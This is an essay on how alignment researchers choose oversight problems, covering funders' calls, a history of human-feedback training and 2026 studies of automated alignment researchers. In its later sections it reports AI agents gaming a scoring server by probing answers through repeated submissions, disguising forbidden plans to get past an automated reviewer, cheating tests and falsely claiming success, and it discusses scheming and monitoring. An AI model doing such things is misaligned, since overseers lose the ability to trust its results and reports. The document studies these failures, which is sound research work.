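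This is good evidence that convenience influences what scientists study and can misdirect a whole field. The harm was mostly in diseases with few researchers, where a moderately promising lead lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points. Such a lead had no significant effect in the quarter of diseases with the most researchers. Oversight research resembles the diseases with few researchers, since perhaps 2–20 people work on weak-to-strong supervision.

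A stand-in with encouraging scores could act like the ruby. Debate on hidden texts, for instance, works well enough to keep people interested. But players in the game knew that a ruby was second best, whereas oversight researchers don't know how useful any stand-in is for the hard case. Hoelzemann and colleagues think the effect could be even stronger when the data are imprecise or biased.

The first results on weak-to-strong supervision, in 2023, were encouraging but incomplete, yet few people seem to have taken up the problem since. The small number of papers is a reason for caution about claiming that such results cause herding. Sparse coding may be a better place to look for it.

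### Telling streetlighting from good judgement

Streetlighting and good prioritisation can produce the same table of papers, since both favour tractable problems. Telling them apart requires knowing what researchers believed when they chose their problems and what they did when the evidence changed.

A survey could ask researchers to rate several problems for importance, chance of progress and chance that results would carry over to the hard case, then compare the ratings with how they spent the following year. Someone who expects theory to be worth twice as much as debate, but works on debate because it will produce a paper, is streetlighting by their own ratings. If their time matches their ratings, the choice is at least sincere. The ratings could still be rationalisations, as Wentworth would suspect, so outside experts should rate the same problems too.

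Changes in how easy a problem is to study could provide a second test. A free tool or a test set with known answers makes a problem easier to study without making it more important, just as a matching mouse gene does for a human gene. More people will probably take up the problem in either kind of field. The fields should differ later, in how many of those people abandon or fix the experiment once someone shows that its results do not carry over.

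Records of abandoned projects and rejected grant applications would fill another gap. Published counts include Wentworth's Bob but not his Alice, so they cannot show whether researchers never try the hard problems or try them often and have nothing to publish.

Even a complete record of oversight researchers' choices would not show how much harm the skew had done, or settle the relevance claim. Geneticists can say that Tangier disease researchers spent years on the wrong gene because somebody eventually found the right one, but oversight researchers have no equivalent discovery against which to judge their choices.

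## How funders, laboratories and publication reward problem choice

Funders and AI companies tend to reward oversight research that produces visible results within a year or two, as Wentworth supposed. But their documents do not show that they always favor measurable work. A fund led by the British government has paid for research in mathematics and economics, and a large philanthropic funder has asked for experiments designed to make oversight methods fail.

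### What three funding calls asked for

OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, launched *Superalignment Fast Grants* in 2023. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, issued *A Call for AI Safety Research* in 2025. In July 2025, governments, companies and charities set up the Alignment Project under the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the terms.

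| | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $10 million | About $40 million planned | £15 million at launch, later over £27 million |
| Typical grant | $100,000 to $2 million | $50,000 to $5 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Oversight problems named | Weak-to-strong supervision; AI help for people who evaluate AI systems | Attacks on methods such as debate; models that exploit human raters' mistakes | Many questions about scalable oversight and debate |
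| Theory | Not mentioned | Eligible, but experiments preferred where possible | Eligible, including complexity theory and game theory |
| Length | One to two years | Usually six months to two years for a single project | Set case by case |
| How the funder judges proposals | No criteria in the announcement | Separate criteria for each of 21 areas | Relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the team |

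OpenAI wanted its Superalignment Fast Grants to attract newcomers. It required no experience in alignment, promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline, and told applicants that the field had "many tractable research problems". Graduate students could get $150,000 for one year, half of it for computing and research costs. *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a notice for researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, gives the length of the larger grants.

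OpenAI advertised the problem's tractability to potential recruits, but it also called the problem one of the most important in the world. The announcement is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI put measurability ahead of importance.

### Where Open Philanthropy set a higher bar

In a guide to its 21 research areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) marked its favourites and warned applicants away from three others. One favourite was control evaluations, in which one team tries to get useful work out of an AI system while another makes the system sabotage that work. The funder suggested using these evaluations to test debate and other oversight methods.

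The funder also wanted studies of models that learn to exploit their human raters. Projects had to involve mistakes by people, not just by a reward model. The funder preferred realistic training and severe mistakes, where a model produces very bad work that people still rate highly. Few of the debate and sandwiching experiments come that close to the hard case.

None of the 21 areas was devoted to training AI systems through debate or weak-to-strong supervision, though applicants could propose new oversight methods in the area on human mistakes. Such training needs models near the frontier, a lot of computing power and specialised software, so it probably yields fewer papers per dollar than testing an existing model. A funder might reasonably leave it to companies, which will do it anyway if it improves their products. But companies have less reason to develop methods whose benefits they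 cannot measure, and the hard case may need such methods.

In another favourite area, researchers try to estimate the chance of misbehaviour too rare to find by running a model many times. If a model does something disastrous once in every billion uses, a million test runs will probably miss it. Open Philanthropy's funding call preferred projects that use a sensible stand-in, events just common enough for brute-force sampling to measure, because researchers can then check their estimates. The relevance claim here is that a method that works on those events also works on much rarer ones.

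The three discouraged areas were new kinds of more transparent models, conceptual work on AI risk (including the nature of agency), and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy wrote that the first two had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to" their tractability, and that work on the third had not made clear progress. It also admitted that it might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals in any of the three.

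This is the clearest written support for the choice claim in any of the calls. The same funder wrote that its other research areas might fail on the first really dangerous systems, and that people had put little effort into aligning superintelligence relative to its importance. It still set a higher bar for the work that addressed this problem most directly.

However, Open Philanthropy had reasons besides measurability. Evaluators who cannot tell a good conceptual proposal from a bad one may waste money even if they are patient. The funder also acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators already knew, and it did not claim to have ranked areas by importance.

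The funder did not exclude the discouraged work. It expected to consider grants of three or six months just to develop a proposal for a new plan to align superintelligence, and it looked for people who had made progress in difficult fields with little feedback. It marked the study of rare misbehaviour as a favourite for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. It required researchers doing other theoretical work to check that real neural networks did not commonly violate their claims. It believed that experiments were usually the better way to study today's language models, but that theory might become more necessary as models improved.

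### Paying theorists by milestone

The Alignment Project's terms seem to disadvantage slow research more. Applicants had to describe their deliverables and timeline, list up to five earlier outputs, and promise "clear, tangible outputs". UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones. At the end, it reviews a final report to check whether they achieved everything they had agreed to.

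The effect on someone like Wentworth's Alice would depend on what counts as a milestone. If she had to solve part of ELK within six months, she would probably fail, but if she had to write an account of three approaches and why each breaks down, she could be paid even if she got stuck. AISI assigned a researcher to help each shortlisted applicant shape the full proposal, so the applicant and researcher could have agreed on milestones of the second kind.

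In practice, the terms did not exclude theorists. UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects, in fields that included mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The fund had about £27 million, so the average grant was around £450,000. OpenAI, which contributed to the fund, listed computational complexity, game theory and cryptography among the fund's subjects.

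UK AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the safety community underrated. But it also acknowledged that many of its alignment questions were about scalable oversight and debate, and said it wanted to develop other areas in the same detail. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, its chief scientist at the time was Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate. Like Open Philanthropy, AISI knew some areas better than others, and its expertise was in the theory of oversight.

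OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI said its money did not influence which projects the fund selected. A company could still benefit from a fund whose priorities already suited it, but this fund includes cryptography and economics, so it is hard to see it as a source of product research.

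In February 2026 the government announced a second round of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. UK AISI has since closed applications and written on the project's page that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Theorists whose work takes ten years cannot plan it around one round of funding.

### What makes a problem attractive to a company

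A company has good reason to prefer oversight problems whose solutions improve its products. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, commenting on *What just happened?*, thought that alignment progress would inevitably help AI companies commercially, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. For example, customers and safety researchers both want a coding assistant to be honest about whether it has fixed a bug.

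Companies also like quick experiments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both saved time by using models instead of human supervisors, since experiments with people are slower and more expensive.

Access to large models gives company researchers a further reason to choose problems that only they can study at full scale. Outsiders will have trouble checking the results. EleutherAI, for example, repeated OpenAI's weak-to-strong work without models as large as GPT-4, so it could not fully test whether the confidence method helps only large student models.

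Researchers do not always get public credit for commercial work. The Anthropic team leader reported publishing less than before, for three reasons. Some of the work was boring, such as applying an obvious technique and overcoming problems specific to Anthropic's training system. Publishing some of it would have revealed proprietary information. Some made models more commercially valuable, so publishing it would have meant arguing with colleagues who worried about helping competitors. More oversight research may therefore go into products than published papers suggest.

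Companies do publish disappointing results. OpenAI reported low scores on reward modelling, and DeepMind reported weak results for debate when nothing was hidden from the judges. Anthropic found that adjusting a model's internal features reduced bias no better than careful prompting did. Open Philanthropy cited this finding in its description of a research area, where it required applicants to compare such methods with simpler ones.

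These papers show that a company can publish a negative result, but not how often it does. Work that stops early may produce nothing to publish. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, knew of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight inside OpenAI and recalled that neither went very far.

### From oversight research to ChatGPT

Ngo argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that "pragmatic alignment" researchers accepted almost any argument that their work would make AI safer, and so ended up speeding up the development they feared. Scalable oversight is an important part of the history he gives. Ngo had also criticised Marks's proposal to score alignment auditing.

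Around 2018, researchers were discussing three related proposals for using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems: one from Christiano, debate from Irving, and recursive reward modelling from Jan Leike. In Ngo's account, the three men's practical work soon had little to do with the theory. They developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they described as a first step, and applied it to language models.

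This produced InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Human raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. By Ngo's reading, the larger model had learned only from written examples. OpenAI then combined these techniques with those of WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. Ngo remembers the WebGPT project's leader presenting it as alignment research, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web.

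Ngo sees the same pattern at the other companies. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant so that researchers would have something to align. Ngo writes that the better oversight methods that were supposed to follow mostly never came.

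The history supports part of the claim about problem choice. Human feedback was the easiest step to build and the most useful for products, and it was developed much further than debate. But others did attempt the next step. OpenAI studied weak-to-strong supervision, and DeepMind and Irving both worked on debate. Ngo overstates his case if he means that nobody tried, though those methods have no documented use in production.

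Ngo's evidence about motives is weaker. He worked alongside many of the people he describes and admits to mistakes of his own, such as voting down a critical post because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, but he relies a good deal on memory and on inferences about what others were thinking. He withdrew a claim about Dario Amodei's publication of the scaling-laws paper after readers gave him new evidence.

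Researchers disagree about how much human feedback mattered to ChatGPT. Christiano thought OpenAI could have produced much the same effect by training the model on good example conversations. In reply, Ngo cited the comparison in which raters judged InstructGPT better. Beth Barnes pointed out that InstructGPT had been trained on the raters' preferences, so their verdict probably exaggerates its advantage. Ngo found this plausible but did not think it changed much.

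### What the critics and defenders agree on

The Anthropic team leader gave Ngo the most detailed reply. The leader would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, and agreed that this was a reason to reconsider if those choices had made things worse. But the leader argued that Ngo had counted the commercial effects of alignment research without properly counting its benefits. If present AI systems were less inclined to avoid causing damage, they could do much more of it, and they could be useless for investigating other AI systems. The leader added that present systems write out much of their reasoning, which people can monitor.

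The team leader also defended starting with the easy step, ordinary human feedback. If someone skips it and goes straight to debate, and the model improves, the improvement may come from the human labels that debate uses, with the arguments adding nothing. Only a comparison with ordinary feedback would show whether the arguments helped.

Ngo replied that asking whether a method works yields too little information. He preferred research driven by curiosity about a surprising result, and gave Darwin's fascination with birds and beetles as a model. As for the missing benefits, he did not think anyone could reliably work out what would have happened without the research. His case gives reason to distrust the claim that oversight research has made AI safer on balance, but it does not establish the displacement claim.

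Another commenter described the consequences of turning down commercially useful work. In early 2023, ACS, a research group in Prague, discussed several ideas for making language models more capable, but did not publish them and carried on with its theory of agents made up of other agents. The commenter reported that the group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding improved in 2026. This is one group's account of itself, but the problem is general, because funders have no paper to read when a group decides not to write one.

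### Short projects, baselines and reviewers

Newcomers to the field feel time pressure most. A commenter on Ngo's essay said small grants and training programmes had forced some junior researchers working on control to start building something "on Day 3", when it might have been better to spend six weeks reading the earlier arguments and two weeks writing proposals. That preparation would leave four weeks for an experiment in a twelve-week programme and about ten months in a one-year fellowship.

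The commenter suspected that mentors would have welcomed a slower start and that the newcomers had misjudged them. If so, a programme could fix much of the problem without waiting for longer grants, by telling people that a good proposal is an acceptable result.

Some useful projects need more time. Building a realistic auditing test like Marks's first one would take most or all of a one-year fellowship, while a student who tried a new technique on an existing set of debate questions could have a result in weeks. But Marks expected a second test to go much faster, so experience may make such projects feasible on a short grant.

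Conference reviewers can add to the pressure by asking for comparisons with established methods on familiar tests. A paper that improves debate on QuALITY can easily provide them, but a first study of human teachers supervising a stronger model has no obvious earlier score to compare with, and recruiting the teachers takes time.

Reviewers have good reason to ask for baselines. Debate would have looked much better in DeepMind's study if the only comparison had been with consultancy. But reviewers do harm when they demand a familiar test rather than a fair comparison. The machine learning conference ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of many rejected papers, so someone could measure how often this happens. They could check whether reviewers mark down oversight papers that introduce a new test, and whether they object to the quality of the evidence or only to the lack of a standard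 benchmark.

Visible output also protects funders and the public from researchers who are fooling themselves. The Anthropic team leader thought that practical applications helped separate real insights from illusory ones, and that people who rely on their own judgement of which ideas are deep tend to fall for intellectual fads.

Ngo also wants accountability, but he asks researchers to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. A funder could include this in a grant agreement. A debate researcher might write that the project assumes judges will detect most flawed arguments on questions they cannot answer themselves, and that the project would end if they did not. The funder could then check that assumption without requiring a high score.

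### Longer grants, prizes and better tests

The invented numbers used earlier to illustrate Wentworth's filter show what longer grants might do. Suppose each grant lasts a year. After three renewal decisions, only 9% of the remaining researchers work on the hard problem. Now suppose funders give everyone three years before making a single decision, with the same chance of a visible result each year:

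- Easy problem: the chance of at least one visible result is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%, and about 90 of the 100 researchers keep their funding.
- Hard problem: the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and about 46 of the 100 keep theirs.

The share working on the hard problem is then 34%, but the funder pays for 300 researcher-years on that problem in the first three years, compared with about 149 under yearly grants. If the problem is a dead end, most of the extra money is wasted. Longer grants therefore make the most sense for a few people whose judgement the funder has other reasons to trust.

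A funder who offers a prize doesn't pay for failed attempts, but researchers bear the risk. A researcher with a 10% chance of winning $1 million after three years of work would earn an average of about $33,000 a year, and most entrants get nothing. A prize for the hard case also needs a judge who can recognise a solution without known answers to check it against. A funder could more easily offer a prize for a well-defined substitute, such as finding a planted fault that every existing auditing method misses.

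Prizes remain untested in oversight research. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had planned to offer more than $2 million in prizes, but the company dropped them and moved the money into the Fast Grants.

Funders could also ask whether a project would happen without their money. UK AISI's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research that would not otherwise take place. This condition directs money away from work that companies would pay for themselves. But the fund also asks applicants to show clear pathways to impact, which may be harder for a theorist than for an engineer.

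Paying for better test tasks has the strongest evidence behind it, though the evidence is indirect, from Hoelzemann and colleagues' work on genetics. A ready-made experiment with human teachers, or a set of models with well-hidden faults, might attract oversight researchers as matching mouse genes attracted geneticists. But convenient leads of middling value also delayed breakthroughs in genetics, so a funder who pays for a test should also pay someone to look for ways a method could pass it and still fail in the hard case.

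## Whether automated researchers relieve or deepen the problem

The displacement claim assumes that people who spend time raising scores have less time for the hard case. AI agents could weaken that claim by doing the scored work. In two studies from 2026, Anthropic's agents raised alignment scores further than people had, and at a much lower hourly cost. Neither study shows that agents can do research that has no score, or that people used the time saved to do such research.

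Both sides of the argument sort research tasks by how easily someone can check the result. *Crisp tasks*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. *Fuzzy tasks* lack such criteria. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, which they call hard to supervise. Working out what a set of honesty tests implies about a much more capable model may be one of these.

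### Nine agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. The agents had to raise PGR, the share of the performance gap that weak supervision closes. The teacher was an open model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, the student predicted which of two chat answers people would prefer.

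Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 an hour. Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour in its later study, so 800 hours of their time would have cost $120,000 before computing costs.

Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared their findings and code. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example received. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic says they still reached almost three times the human score. Giving the agents a fixed sequence of steps also made them do worse, because they could no longer run a quick test of an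 idea before starting a long experiment.

The comparison between the agents and people was uneven. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would have put in about 112 hours. They were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The forum post *Takes on automating alignment* argues that people could have beaten the agents by running as many experiments. That may be true, but it would have taken them far longer, and the purpose of using agents is to save that time.

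### What unlimited scoring did to the result

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On coding questions, where the student had to judge whether a program was right, agents ran the programs to get the answer. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often right.

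Other tricks exploited the scoring server, which accepted unlimited submissions. An agent could change its answer to one test question, resubmit, and learn the correct answer from whether PGR rose or fell. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the version that scored best on the test, used it to train the next model, and repeated the process.

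None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions did not help much either, because the agents rationed them and carried on unless the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that used such shortcuts. It had also used chat preferences for the main run because they were the hardest task to game, so the tricks specific to mathematics and coding do not explain the 0.97. It is harder to rule out that selection inflated the score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring made their test set in effect "a validation set", meaning data researchers use to choose between methods. A score on such data overstates how well the chosen method will do on new questions.

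As a hypothetical example, suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 percentage points. Correcting five wrong answers raises accuracy by half a point and PGR by 0.025. If the PGR of one method varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.075 above the average, and some of that advantage will disappear on new questions. Both effects are small compared with the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, so the agents almost certainly improved on the earlier methods. But 0.97 is a poor estimate of how close they came to the ceiling, especially if they repeated this selection over many generations of models.

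### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

To test the agents' ideas on other tasks, the researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding. They could adjust a method's settings but not add or remove components. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human score on coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding, because it relied on the student's unaided predictions, which were much weaker there.

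These results are better evidence than the headline figure, since nobody designed the methods for those tasks. However, a test of transfer needs a new task, not just new questions. Each of the three tasks had a second test set that was harder or came from a different source, and on mathematics and coding the agents' shortcuts worked on that set too. A score on unfamiliar questions therefore did not show whether a method had used the teacher's labels at all.

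The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's news page calls this the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also calls it the best. The technical write-up gives its PGR on the chat task as 0.78, well below the top score of 0.97. The write-up is more specific and is probably right. If so, nobody has reported testing the top-scoring method on a production model.

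The method uses the strong model's own leanings to estimate how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, then corrects the labels accordingly. Sonnet 4's leanings on the production data were too weak for the method to work. The researchers suspect they measured these leanings badly, because they only asked the model to choose A or B in a single word. The practical value of the high scores is still unproven, though one failed trial of one method cannot show that the agents' ideas fail on large models.

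A high PGR also may not mean much in the hard case. The agents made much faster progress on the stand-in, but they did not make it more like the hard case. They did nothing to make the students better at predicting their teachers or to replace the small model with human teachers, and their score did not reward either change. Several of their best methods reward the student for confident or consistent answers. One of them, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that might represent truth and gives more weight to training examples where that pattern agrees with the teacher. Canavan and colleagues had found that related methods can follow a noticeable but misleading feature instead of the truth.

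### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a broader study with stronger safeguards. They chose ten common faults, such as flattery and deception. For each one, they gave five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it. The trained models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each training run took about 30 minutes.

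The agents tried to raise the score on three to five public benchmarks at once. The researchers combined the results in a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was any benchmark it didn't improve. They rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, and they hid one more benchmark from the agents.

| Fault | Share of the gap to a perfect score closed | What the hidden benchmark tested |
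|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventures |
| Deception | 82% | A different kind of incentive to deceive |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Helping with disguised harmful requests | 67% | A new family of disguises |
| Social bias | 60% | Stories with two characters |
| Privacy violations | 57% | European data-protection rules |
| Power seeking | 41% | Text adventures the agents had not used |
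| Claims that a source does not support | 40% | Summaries of documents |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Flattery | 26% | Repeated pressure over a false claim |

The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also behaved better in almost every comparison when another AI system invented new situations in conversation to provoke the fault. But when agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so gains from using agents to raise a single score, as in the April study, may also fail to generalise.

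The check on general abilities could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points, as Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A company would probably notice a drop of that size in a product.

The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. These people had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. In a separate test, the agents did no better when they started from the human ideas.

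A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In some, it had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. The researchers reported no methods from the flagged attempts. The real rate could be higher, since the monitor was another Claude model and nobody knows what it missed.

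In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of automated audit to choose among more than 50 attempts, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

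Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks existed for them. They contrast these faults with hard-to-supervise problems, such as scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Their agents cannot work on a fault that has no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues warn that some faults have none because they were too minor in weaker models to seem worth measuring.

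### From crisp problems to fuzzy ones

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment team and co-wrote the April study, made the hopeful argument in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Like others who want each generation of AI to help align the next, he thinks people only need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He argues that if humans could eventually have solved the problem, such a model can too.

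He expects to get there gradually. Anthropic's models already write almost all of the team's research code and read most of the transcripts that people used to read. He thinks agents can take over areas where researchers can measure progress, such as scalable oversight and weak-to-strong supervision, which both use PGR. In other areas, people could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and revise it until it became hard to game. Very little of his team's time goes to decisions that require research taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are promising. Agents that lack taste could try many ideas and keep the ones that work.

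Wen and colleagues say that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour taken from vaguer and riskier ideas, which need human judgement most. Agents could reverse this displacement by working on the well-specified problems, leaving researchers more time for the others.

Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will help with fuzzier tasks. When the April study appeared, Leike (2026) described such tasks as problems on which people can give only weak supervision. For example, people who are mediocre judges of research plans might still train a model to write excellent ones. If that worked, the agents would have made themselves more useful on fuzzy problems by working on a crisp one.

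Whether it would work depends on the relevance claim. Researchers would have to take a method that scored well on chat preferences and apply it to a task where nobody can score the result. Leike calls scalable oversight measurable because of PGR, while Chen and colleagues, two of whom worked on the April study, call it hard to supervise. Both descriptions are accurate if Leike means the stand-in task and Chen and colleagues mean the tasks that nobody can score.

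Leike acknowledges that there has been little progress on this step. His team spent a good part of 2025 applying oversight research to hard fuzzy tasks and did not get far. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels did not benefit from reasoning, so its methods had little to add. If he is right, the need for labels led the team to the wrong tasks, as critics of streetlighting would expect. But the team's choice to work on fuzzy problems is evidence against the claim that it cares only about what it can measure.

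### A safety assessment that is wrong and convincing

Bowkis and colleagues do not dispute that agents can do crisp research, but they are concerned about the judgement an automated programme must eventually produce about whether the next model is safe. They imagine each generation of agents helping people estimate the chance that the next one is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Even if none of the agents is scheming, the estimate could be badly wrong.

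No experiment can measure that chance directly, so people have to infer it from indirect evidence. They may make systematic errors in doing so, and an agent that learns from their approval will learn those errors too.

People make such mistakes without help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, the medium in which most nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists abandoned it because of the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Being wrong about the aether for decades did little harm, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

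Automation could make the errors harder to find. An agent may make mistakes no human colleague would, such as choosing a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming. It may eventually rely on arguments people cannot follow. Agents also produce so much work that tired reviewers may approve it too readily. If agents start designing their own measures of progress, a flaw in one measure will affect every project that uses it.

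Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers then report favourable results. Each paper had a 90% chance of reporting a favourable result if the model was safe and a 30% chance if it was scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming drops to about 1 in 59,000.

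Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how models behave. The assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case a scheming model passes the tests as often as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more papers with the same assumption would hardly change it. Agents can produce this kind of evidence with very little effort, and a developer who goes by the number of papers will become much too confident.

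The August study illustrates how easily this dependence arises. Claude models surveyed the literature, proposed the methods, checked the code, looked for cheating, and ran and scored the conversations that tested the results. The agents also tended to follow the best-known papers. For flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, and for power seeking 95% did. Public benchmarks and fixed scoring rules provided a partly independent check, but fuzzy research may have no such check.

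Bowkis and colleagues have not measured how often agents make errors that reviewers miss, but they cite evidence of more obvious failures. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases. People can catch most such failures today. The April researchers also caught their agents' tricks, but they had the correct answers and could see that a method that ignored the teacher was not solving the problem.

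Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how much reviewers would miss by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. They would test how much information survived by having another agent try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies.

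### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (April 2025) takes a position between these two. He separates empirical alignment research, which looks like normal science, from conceptual research, which people can evaluate mostly by thinking about it. He is optimistic about automating empirical research because people have a good record of judging normal science, but he expects more trouble with conceptual research.

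He also distinguishes both kinds from work that only has to raise a score, which is easier to evaluate than either. The April study is of this easiest kind. The August study is closer to normal science, since the researchers tested the methods in several new settings, but the agents themselves still worked towards a score. Neither study tested the conceptual research that Carlsmith considers hardest.

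Carlsmith thinks success with empirical research could help a great deal with the rest. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how training generalises, how to detect scheming, and which oversight methods help people judge difficult work. People could then use the best of these oversight methods to evaluate conceptual research. This is more promising than expecting one good weak-to-strong method to transfer, because the experiments would be about evaluation. But the experiments would still need stand-in tasks with known answers, so the relevance claim applies to them too.

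Leike argues that human researchers will be able to check the work of a human-level automated researcher because alignment research is their area of expertise. But Carlsmith notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. For example, Wentworth thinks work on debate is useless for systems much smarter than humans, while the UK government's AI Security Institute funds it. An agent trained on one side's approval would learn that side's opinion, so agreement among a thousand copies of it would not resolve the disagreement.

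When reviewers cannot judge a piece of work, they can still consider how it was made. Carlsmith's example is a textbook on string theory, which a reader may trust because professors wrote it. Researchers usually have good evidence that their human colleagues are trying to get things right. They have less evidence of this for an AI system, so they need to be better at judging the work itself.

### What happens to the time that agents save

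Paper counts will not show whether agents have relieved the problem. Suppose a field publishes 80 crisp papers and 20 fuzzy ones a year, and agents multiply the crisp ones by ten. The fuzzy share falls from 20% to about 2%, even though nobody has stopped working on fuzzy problems. A test for displacement would have to track what people did with the hours they saved, which neither of Anthropic's studies reports.

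Some of the time will go into checking what the agents do. Suppose a team spends 90% of its time running experiments and 10% interpreting the results. If agents take over the experiments and produce ten times as many results, interpreting them will fill the team's whole week, unless agents can help with that too. A commenter on Leike's essay added that fuzzy decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, are scattered through supposedly crisp work, so people cannot check them all.

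People will also spend time building tests. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tasks difficult to game and still failed to anticipate the agents' tricks. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand before accepting each benchmark. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. Designing tests that resemble the hard case more closely would be some of the most useful work people could do, but if they just give agents more scores to raise, they will still be choosing problems because they are easy to measure.

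Outside Anthropic, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact built a system to speed up its own research. In *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026), the team reports that the system was not valuable for that purpose, though it was useful for collecting examples of how automated research fails. This is one team's experience with one system, but it suggests that agents can do well on a chosen problem without saving researchers much time on their ordinary work.

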